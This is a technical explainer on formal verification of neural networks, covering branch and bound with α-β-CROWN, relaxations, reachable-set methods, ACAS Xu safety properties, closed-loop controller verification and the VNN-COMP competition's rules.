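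### Branch and bound

Suppose the property is that y is at most 2.5. A bound of 3 does not prove it. The bound x1 + 2 is highest at x1 = 1, so the verifier can run the real network there, for instance at (1, 0). The output is 2, so this is a false alarm, and the verifier splits a ReLU:

| Case | Linear bound on y | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | undecided |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
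| h1 on | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2x1 | 2 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the property holds. Checking every combination of phases would have taken four cases. The saving is larger in bigger networks, where one proved case can cover many combinations.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The verifier keeps a queue of cases, takes one out and calculates its bound. If the bound proves the property, the verifier discards the case. If not, it picks a ReLU, splits the case by that ReLU's phase (active or inactive), and puts both halves back in the queue. If the queue empties, the property holds. The method is complete for ReLU networks because a case in which every ReLU's phase is fixed is a linear program.

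A verifier can also split the input set, for example into x1 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 0. This works well for controllers with a few inputs, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes it as intractable for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Planet also combined relaxation with a search over phases, but it solved a linear program at each step, and linear programming solvers run mostly on CPUs. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can handle thousands of cases in parallel. Each bound may be looser than one from a linear program, but the verifier can examine far more cases in the same time.

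### How α-β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α-β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, is built around this loop. In the experiments of Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, it first ran an adversarial attack to look for a counterexample, then tried to prove the property without splitting, and began branch and bound only if both failed. For smaller networks it can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, according to the team's account in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

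The α in the name refers to the free slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the toy network's property is that y is never less than x1. The lower lines give

y ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2).

If both slopes are 0, the bound is only y ≥ 0, which is not enough when x1 is positive. If both are 1, the bound is y ≥ 2x1, which is not enough when x1 is negative. If both are 1/2, the bound is y ≥ x1, which proves the property without splitting. α-β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step optimization also used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the proof unsound.

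The β stands for multipliers that take account of splits. If the verifier had left both slopes at 0 and split both ReLUs instead, then in the case with both off, y would be 0 and it would have to prove that x1 is at most 0. The conditions for this case, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, imply that, but plain bound propagation maximizes x1 over the whole square, which gives 1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this weakness to linear bounds treating each neuron independently, which leaves them unable to pass on the conditions of a split.

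The remedy is to give each condition a multiplier that is at least 0. Since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at most 0 in this case, subtracting positive multiples of them can only increase the right-hand side:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0, which completes the proof. α-β-CROWN optimizes the multipliers together with the slopes.

It also uses cuts (*cutting planes*), including the ones that BICCOS derives from refuted cases. They enter the bound through multipliers of their own.

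In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons. On the toy property "y is at most 2.5", it has the same effect as Planet's tightening, but without solving a linear program. The verifier discards every input with x1 below 0.5, which lowers the bound to 2.4 and proves the property without a split.

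Clip-and-Verify can cut both problem size and running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, according to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). These networks are used as evidence that a controlled system will settle into its target state.

### Choosing which neuron to split

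Splitting a poorly chosen neuron early in the search duplicates work in every case below it. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much the bound would improve from splitting each neuron. FSB, the usual choice in α-β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, then tries splitting each one and calculates the resulting bounds.

Davis and colleagues looked two splits ahead instead of one, but only for the first few decisions, where a good choice saves the most. On image networks in α-β-CROWN, this reduced proof time by an average of 15% to 24% when branch and bound was needed, and solved two more problems. Results in Marabou were more uneven. On one benchmark with 235 problems, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47, but on four networks for handwritten digits the change ranged from three fewer to eleven more out of 500. Looking ahead also takes time, so one easy problem went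 from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

Li and colleagues use the false alarm to choose which neuron to split. They look at the corner of the input box where the linear bound is worst to find where the relaxation went wrong. In their example, two neurons have equal influence on the output, but one has inputs from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. If the false alarm puts their inputs at 8 and 0 respectively, the upper line is too high by 1.0 for the first neuron and by 2.0 for the second. Splitting the second therefore removes twice as much error, even though its range is smaller.

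Their rule counts only errors in the upper line, because the verifier can already reduce errors in the lower line by adjusting α. On one network for small color photographs, counting errors in both lines raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on the problems that both versions solved.

Results against the established rules were mixed:

| Network | BaBSR: mean branches, time | Li and colleagues: mean branches, time | FSB: mean branches, time |
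|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

The new rule beat BaBSR on two networks and lost to it on the other two, while FSB had the lowest average time on three of the four. A few very hard problems dominate these averages. On the Deep network, BaBSR's median number of branches was one.

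Splitting can make a bound worse. CROWN's original rule sets each lower slope to 0 or 1 according to the neuron's range, so a tighter range can switch the slope and loosen the final bound. Splitting can also loosen the bound when the slopes are optimized. Ren and colleagues found that this was rare in α-β-CROWN. On four of their five networks, at least 97% of the paths through the search had bounds that never got worse, but on the fifth only 72% did. Because bounds usually improve steadily, Ren and colleagues split several ReLUs at once and then search for the point where the case first becomes provable, which cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

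### The limit of treating neurons separately

No choice of slopes can bring the toy network's bound below 3 without splitting or tightening the neurons' ranges. Planet's triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between −2 and 2. At the input (1, 0), the two triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, although the real neurons both give 1. The relaxed network can therefore reach 3, and a method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot exclude that point.

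Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, investigated how much this matters in practice. They unified the existing linear-relaxation methods in one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best bounds any method in it could achieve. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small color photographs, and some had been trained for robustness. Even these bounds did little to close the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the upper limit that attacks established, so better optimization of the same relaxation would not have helped much.

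A constraint that covers both neurons does better. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Then x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2, and since both inputs lie between −1 and 1, neither z1 + z2 nor z1 − z2 can go beyond 2 in either direction. This is the same as

|z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.

A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. Analyzing each neuron separately misses this bound because it treats the possible pairs (z1, z2) as a full square with a corner at (2, 2), which the network could reach only if x1 were 2.

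Such constraints are harder to find in a large network, which has too many groups of neurons to examine them all. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together, proved more images robust than DeepPoly on all eight of the sigmoid and tanh networks for which Shi and colleagues collected results, but α-β-CROWN without splitting proved more than PRIMA on all eight. On one six-layer sigmoid network, DeepPoly proved 30 out of 100 images robust, PRIMA 53, and α-β-CROWN without splitting 62. Joint constraints therefore do not always give better results than well-optimized lines, at least for curved activations, where the verifier has more freedom in placing the lines.

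Other theorems concern which functions a network can represent in a form that is easy to bound. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it closely and for which even interval bounds are nearly exact. In principle, loose interval bounds are therefore due to the particular network rather than the task. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a network by training, or establish how large it must be.

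Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations*, showed that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extended this result to relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly, which remain incomplete even when they describe any fixed number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible. Dividing the input set into suitable pieces restores completeness, which helps to explain why the leading verifiers combine relaxation with splitting.

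### Curves, products and softmax

Bounding needs only a straight line above the activation function and another below it, and such lines exist for any continuous function on a finite range. For example, a sigmoid curve bends downward for inputs between 0 and 2, so the line between its endpoints lies below the curve and the tangent at 1 lies above it. These two lines are never more than 0.047 apart on this range. If the input range crosses zero, the curve bends upward below zero and downward above it, so the verifier must place the lines more carefully, but the same method works.

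Products need a different argument. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot be negative, and neither can p(1 − q). Multiplying these out gives

p + q − 1 ≤ pq ≤ p.

At p = q = 0.5, the true product is 0.25 and the bounds are 0 and 0.5. Similar inequalities cover other ranges. Products appear in attention and in LSTMs, which are networks for sequences that multiply signals by "gates" between 0 and 1.

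*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) showed how to combine such pieces into bounds for attention. It bounds the products that give the attention scores, then splits softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bounds each in turn. Finally, it bounds the products of the resulting probabilities and the values that attention averages.

Transformers are hard to bound tightly because softmax is broken into steps that are bounded separately. Suppose there are two scores, each between 0 and 1. The true probability of the first lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Using intervals at each step, the exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72 and their sum between 2 and 5.44, so the probability appears to lie between 0.18 and 1.36. The upper limit is impossibly high because the same exponential appears in the numerator and the denominator, and the step-by-step calculation lets it be large in the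 first and small in the second. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals but have the same problem. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, apply the idea behind α to attention by adding adjustable parameters to the linear bounds on its inner products.

### Splitting functions that never become linear

Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes its error, while splitting a curve only reduces it. If the verifier splits the sigmoid above at 1, the largest gap between the lines falls from 0.047 to about 0.012, and further splits shrink it more but never to zero. A property that holds with some margin can still be proved this way, but the search may never end for a property that holds with no margin.

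GenBaB, introduced by Shi and colleagues and now part of α-β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. The best place to split a curve is often not the midpoint of the range, so GenBaB precomputes a table for each network of the split points that minimize the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides. Building the table took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 13 minutes for an LSTM, and it can be reused for every input.

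GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. During the first bounding run, it saves lines that express each neuron directly in terms of the inputs. To estimate the effect of a split, it recalculates only the lines next to the neuron and uses the saved lines to express the result in terms of the inputs. BaBSR drops the corresponding terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

Shi and colleagues tested this on networks that classify small color photographs, with a radius of 1/255 and a limit of five minutes per image. They left out images that plain CROWN could already prove and those that an attack could break. The table gives the number proved out of 100, first without and then with splitting:

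| Activation | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 layers of 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 16 → 24 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | 44 → 82 | 27 → 39 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 4 → 22 |

The choice of which neuron to split mattered most. On the smaller sine network, splitting at midpoints with an adapted version of BaBSR raised the number verified from 4 to only 9. The new scoring rule raised it to 56, and the prepared split points raised it to 60. The benefit was much smaller on the wider networks, which are still tiny by practical standards. All of these networks had been adversarially trained. On two of the eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, splitting led to no new proofs. It helped with LSTMs and, more strongly, with small vision transformers.

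GenBaB can also verify properties other than robustness. One benchmark uses a network that takes the demand for electricity and proposes how to run a set of power plants. The verifier must show that the plan respects physical constraints, such as the balance between power generated and power used, which involve sines, squares and products. GenBaB treats the network and the constraints as a single calculation. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

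### Bounds for language models

Language models present all the difficulties described so far, and errors accumulate over long inputs. Researchers usually perturb a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model, because the text itself cannot change by a small amount.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares two verification methods on a recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. It perturbs one character's embedding and measures how large a change each method can prove harmless as that character moves further back in the text. A method that stored its approximation errors as intervals could not certify any radius from 128 characters back. A zonotope method that turned those errors into shared symbols still certified radii of 0.042 to 0.115 at 1,024 characters, but took 135 seconds, compared with 3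 for the first method. In an initial run, an attack found no way to change the prediction within a radius of 10 once the character was at least eight places back. The true safe radius may therefore be around a hundred times larger than the certified one, but with only six samples, the evidence is only suggestive.

The largest language model in these studies is GPT-2, a 2019 transformer with 124 million parameters, very small compared with current models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that GPT-2's next token stays the same under small changes to the embeddings. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and computing how every token's score depends on the input is intractable, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of candidates. The test used 50 samples per perturbation size.

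*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models, with CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that encloses the output of each layer in turn. Bounding methods can therefore be run on a complete but old language model, though only for tiny changes around one input at a time. The next-token property is also easy to write down because the model's original prediction defines the safe set, so a proof shows that the next token stays the same but not that it was a good one.

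## Verification against a known safe set of outputs

The methods described so far bound one quantity at a time, such as the gap between two class scores. A verifier can also compute the *reachable set*, which contains every output the network can produce from the input set X, and then check whether this set lies inside the safe set S. This approach suits networks whose safe outputs an engineer can write down in advance, such as many controllers.

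### Exact reachable sets for ReLU layers

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* builds the output set one layer at a time, starting from a polytope (a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities) or a union of polytopes. Multiplying by the weights and adding the constants turns each polytope into another one. The layer's n ReLUs then have 2^n possible on/off patterns. For each pattern, the method takes the part of the polytope where the "on" coordinates are positive and the others are not, and sets those others to zero. Each result is a polytope, possibly empty, and their union is the layer's exact output set.

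In the toy network, the first layer's weights map the input square to the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The part with both neurons on is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two parts with only one neuron on collapse onto the triangle's sides along the axes, and the part with both neurons off collapses to (0, 0). The last layer adds the two coordinates, so the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 2.

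The pieces rarely fit together so neatly, and each one can split again in the next layer. Two layers of ten neurons can produce up to 2^20 pieces, or about a million. The method therefore has the same problem of exponential growth as the exact verifiers.

### Estimates from simulations

The same three researchers also developed an approximate method that doesn't need ReLUs. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, require only that each activation is monotone, meaning that its output never falls as its input rises. This covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but not sine or GELU. The method works as follows:

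1. Cover X with small boxes of radius δ and run the network at the center of each.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, find the largest and smallest weighted sum that the box allows. Because the activation is monotone, the neuron's extreme outputs occur at these two values.
3. Take the largest change in any neuron's output as the radius for the next layer, and repeat up to the last layer.

The final radius limits how far the output can move from the simulated one. Together, boxes of that radius around each simulated output are certain to contain the reachable set.

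On the toy network, the method gives an upper bound on y of 2.5 with 16 boxes (δ = 0.25) and 2.1 with 400 boxes (δ = 0.05). For a single box, its estimate is never tighter than the one from interval bound propagation, which keeps a separate range for each neuron instead of one radius for the whole layer. Using many small boxes makes up for this when there are few inputs. An input set with sides of length 1 needs about (1/(2δ))^n boxes for n inputs. At δ = 0.05, that is 100 boxes for two inputs and 10^784 for a 28-by-28 image. Xiang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot arm with two joints.

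### Star sets and zonotopes

Many later tools represent the reachable set as a *star set*. It has a center c, direction vectors v1 to vm, and a list of linear constraints P on the coefficients:

all points c + a1·v1 + … + am·vm for which a1, …, am satisfy P.

A zonotope is a star whose coefficients can independently take any value from −1 to 1. Passing a star through a layer's weights is a matrix multiplication that changes only the star's center and directions.

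The exact method for handling an unstable ReLU splits the star in two. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second copy. The approximate method keeps one star and adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output, constrained by the three inequalities of Planet's triangle.

For the toy network, the approximate star gives outputs from 0 to 3. The zonotope in the previous section gave −1 to 3, and the true range is 0 to 2. The star is tighter because it can include the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which a zonotope cannot. However, finding the range of a star requires solving a linear program, while finding the range of a zonotope requires only a sum of absolute values. Some tools therefore use zonotopes to find the stable neurons quickly and stars to handle the rest.

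Stars also link outputs to inputs, so if an exact star overlaps the unsafe region, the coefficients at any point in the overlap identify an input that causes the violation.

### Safe polytopes and unsafe polytopes

Suppose the safe set S is the polytope of all outputs y with Cy ≤ d, where each row i gives one inequality cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ. The reachable set lies inside S exactly when, for every row, the largest value of cᵢ·y over the reachable set is at most dᵢ. The verifier can therefore solve a separate maximization for each row. A classifier with ten classes needs nine maximizations, one for each incorrect class.

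An unsafe region needs different treatment, because an output is bad only if it satisfies *all* the inequalities at once. Suppose the toy network's outputs are h1 and h2, and the unsafe region is h1 ≥ 1.5 and h2 ≥ 1.5. Each output can reach 2, so checking either inequality alone can't rule out a violation. But h1 + h2 is never more than 2, so the two inequalities can't both hold. The verifier therefore has to test them jointly, by checking whether any piece of the reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. Approximation can easily make such a proof fail. The triangle relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.5, the corner of the unsafe region, so a verifier that uses it must first tighten its bounds or split a neuron.

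### Working backwards from the safe set

A verifier can also start from a set of outputs and find its *preimage*, which is the set of all inputs that lead there. This is useful when a property fails, because it shows where the network is still safe. The toy network violates "y is at most 1", for example at (1, 0), but most of the input square satisfies it. Each on/off case covers a quarter of the square, which has a total area of 4:

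| Case | y | Area of the case | Area where y ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 2x1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| only h1 on | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| only h2 on | x1 − x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| both off | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the condition x1 ≤ 0.5 keeps a triangle half as wide and half as tall as the original, so a quarter of the area remains. In the second, the line x1 + x2 = 1 cuts off a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which has an area of 0.25. The third case is the mirror image of the second. The preimage has an area of 2.75, or 68.75% of the square.

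Larger networks have too many cases to list, so practical methods approximate the preimage from inside or outside. An upper bound on y gives an inner approximation. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 guarantees y ≤ 1 only along the edge x1 = −1, which has no area. Splitting h1 raises the guaranteed share of the square to 33.3%, and splitting both neurons gives the full 68.75%. Lower bounds give an outer approximation. Since y is at least 2x1, every input in the preimage has x1 ≤ 0.5, which leaves 75% of the square. Adding the lower bounds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 reduces this to the exact preimage.

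*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha et al., 2023) computes outer approximations of preimages. It bounds the inputs that satisfy a condition on the output, using adjustable multipliers to include that condition in the calculation, much as β-CROWN handles splits. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates the preimage from inside or outside with a union of polytopes, and splits the problem further to improve the fit. An inner approximation of the safe outputs' preimage proves that at least a certain share of X is safe. If an outer approximation of the *unsafe* outputs' preimage is empty, the whole property is proved.

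### ACAS Xu

The best-known example of a safe set written in advance comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 MB, to replace its lookup table of more than 2 GB, which scored each possible maneuver. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

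In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties based on the geometry of an encounter. If an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, for instance, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on a single network, which makes 186 problems. The table combines the properties with the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues:

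| Property | Situation | Requirement | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | same as 1 | "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead, approaching | "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 |
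| 5 | intruder close, approaching from the left | strong right turn | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | intruder close, previous advisory weak right | strong left turn | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 |

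The first runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Reluplex returned no result for property 7, or for property 1 on four of the networks. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, α-β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems. PyRAT proved property 1 in under three seconds on every network, and α-β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.4 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with GPUs.

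A network can fail a property without being faulty. The three networks that fail properties 3 and 4 cover cases in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute. "Clear of conflict" may be a sensible answer there, and Katz and colleagues excluded these networks from their tests of both properties. The proofs are also narrow in scope, as property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead.

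### Where a safe set comes from

The ACAS Xu properties express rules that a pilot would recognize. Constraints can also come from physical law, as in the power-grid benchmark from the previous section, in which a network proposes how to run a set of power plants. In 2026, α-β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, refuting six. The network can't satisfy the physical equations perfectly, so the property has to allow some violation. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers chose the tolerance and the range of demand partly by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. A proof shows that the plan stays within a tolerance chosen to make a good benchmark, which may differ from what a grid operator would accept.

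A trusted reference can also define S. In a benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, the network's output must stay within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula:

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

Nine tools solved all 60 problems. For a network that predicts where a record is stored in a database, the reference is the record's actual position. For a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft equipment, engineers at Collins Aerospace specified expected ranges. In local robustness, the reference is the label of a single image.

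A safe set of this kind is only as good as its reference. Where the linear formula steers badly, the proof guarantees that the network steers almost as badly, and if an image is mislabeled, it guarantees that the network consistently gives that wrong label.

### When the safe set lies in the state space

For many controllers, whether a command is safe depends on the situation. Gentle braking is fine if the next car is 100 meters away but dangerous if it is 10 meters away. Engineers can instead specify a safe set of *states*, such as positions and speeds, but they then have to analyze the network together with the machine it controls.

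A closed-loop verifier starts from a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network can give in those states. It then uses the equations of motion to bound where those commands can take the system by the next control step, and repeats from there. Any overestimate enlarges the starting set for the next step, so errors can grow quickly.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such problems. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 meters plus the distance that the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the proof has to cover 50 steps. All four tools succeeded. Other problems were harder, as results from three of the tools show:

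| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a target height | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, controller trained on sets | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
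| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no result | no proof |

The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets because they can multiply the shared symbols. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the motion. It had to divide the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after shrinking the range of each initial position and velocity to a hundredth of its original size.

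In the robot problem, training the second controller on whole sets of states instead of single points let CORA verify it about 180 times faster than the ordinary controller.

The docking problem has remained unsolved for years, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, which requires the spacecraft's speed to stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. The margin is also tiny from the start. In the worst initial state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the speed breaks the proof.

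A tool may refute a property because no controller could satisfy it. One problem uses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending, and its vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach refuted the property for the two fastest descents, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, but the problem's equations show that no network could have passed at those speeds. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up at the highest permitted acceleration, a third of gravity, the separation can fall below 100 feet after two seconds. At that point the aircraft are still 23 seconds apart horizontally, so this is not yet a near collision. At 22.5 feet per second, both tools proved the property for a pilot who always chose the middle permitted acceleration and refuted it for one who always chose the worst.

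These proofs also depend on how the model connects the controller to the machine. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller fails its specification, although the other three tools had verified it.

The controllers in these problems have at most 1,000 neurons, and most of the proofs cover only a few seconds. A *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe, can remove the time limit. It is often another neural network. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that the system always moves from one marked state to another. The system then stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a marked state. In the 2026 competition, α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12 problems of this kind, proving six and refuting six. These problems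 had only two to six state variables, because the proof must cover the whole state space.

### Properties that compare two runs

Requirements that compare two runs have no fixed safe set, because the acceptable output of one run depends on the other. For example, databases use networks to estimate how many records a query will return, and *monotonicity* requires that a broader query never get a lower estimate. *Equivalence* requires two networks to agree, as when a small network replaces a larger one.

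*Global robustness* requires similar inputs to give similar outputs throughout a region. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output of the network f as follows:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in the region that differ by at most ε in each input.

Unlike the version for class labels, this one is achievable, because it only limits how quickly a score may change.

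A verifier can turn such a property into an ordinary one by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating the difference between their outputs as the output of the combined network. But bounding each copy separately is far too imprecise. In the toy network, linear bounds place both outputs between 0 and 3, so the resulting bound on their difference is 3, however close the inputs are.

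Tracking the differences through the network works better. Suppose the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The inputs of each ReLU then differ by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y changes by at most 0.4. Drawing a line above the difference, as CROWN does for an ordinary ReLU, lowers this bound to 0.3. The verifier can then split on whether the first copy's neuron has a higher or lower input than the second's. Splitting on both neurons lowers the bound to 0.2, which is exact.

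SABRE, the tool that Fukuda and colleagues built, splits on these differences instead of on the phases of individual neurons. They tested it on 817 problems. RaVeN, an earlier method without splitting, solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204:

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
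| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| Small color photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Splitting individual neurons worked better on the color photographs, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close together. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that each split on a difference has less effect in this network because it has many unstable neurons. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing which copy has the higher input does not determine how much of the difference passes through the ReLU.

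Comparing two runs is clearly harder than checking one. SABRE and RaVeN together solved fewer than half of the ACAS Xu problems in up to seven minutes each, whereas three tools can now settle all the original ACAS Xu properties in under two minutes. For the image networks, the results are not "global" over the whole space of images, because both inputs had to lie within at most 12/256 of the same test image.

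Before version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB query language, benchmark designers often had to change a network because the language could not express the property they wanted to verify. For the taxiing controller, they added a connection that copied the inputs to the output so the property could refer to both. For the power grid, they built the physical equations into the network because the first version of the language had no trigonometric functions. The new version allows nonlinear operations and has a formal grammar. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the 2026 competition's main track had a version in the new format, and the tools could read most of them.

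The competition also included new relational problems based on ACAS Xu. In the monotonicity benchmark, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they can prove monotonicity. In another benchmark, which used pairs of networks with the same structure, α-β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted the other four.

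## What the annual tool competition measures

Developers often test their verifiers with networks, machines and time limits they choose themselves, which makes published results hard to compare. VNN-COMP, the competition behind many of the figures in the previous sections, removes most of those differences by running every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. It grew out of a workshop in 2019, according to its website, and has taken place every year since 2020.

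### The rules

An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 200 test images. Research groups and companies propose the benchmarks, each with a script that generates instances from a random seed. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organizers release the final instances, so they can prepare for a kind of problem but can't store the answers in advance.

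The participants then vote on the benchmarks. Those that at least half of the participants vote for go into the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and the rest go into the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

The organizers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or one of two types with fewer cores and a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which are supposed to add up to no more than six hours. In the regular track, the limits range from 20 seconds per instance for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a large image network. One benchmark in the extended track allows an average of an hour. The competition therefore measures what a verifier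 can do in minutes or at most a few hours.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether that is "the property holds" or a valid counterexample. It gets nothing if it gives up or runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels 15 successes. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed within the limit. The organizers then rescale the points on each benchmark:

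benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

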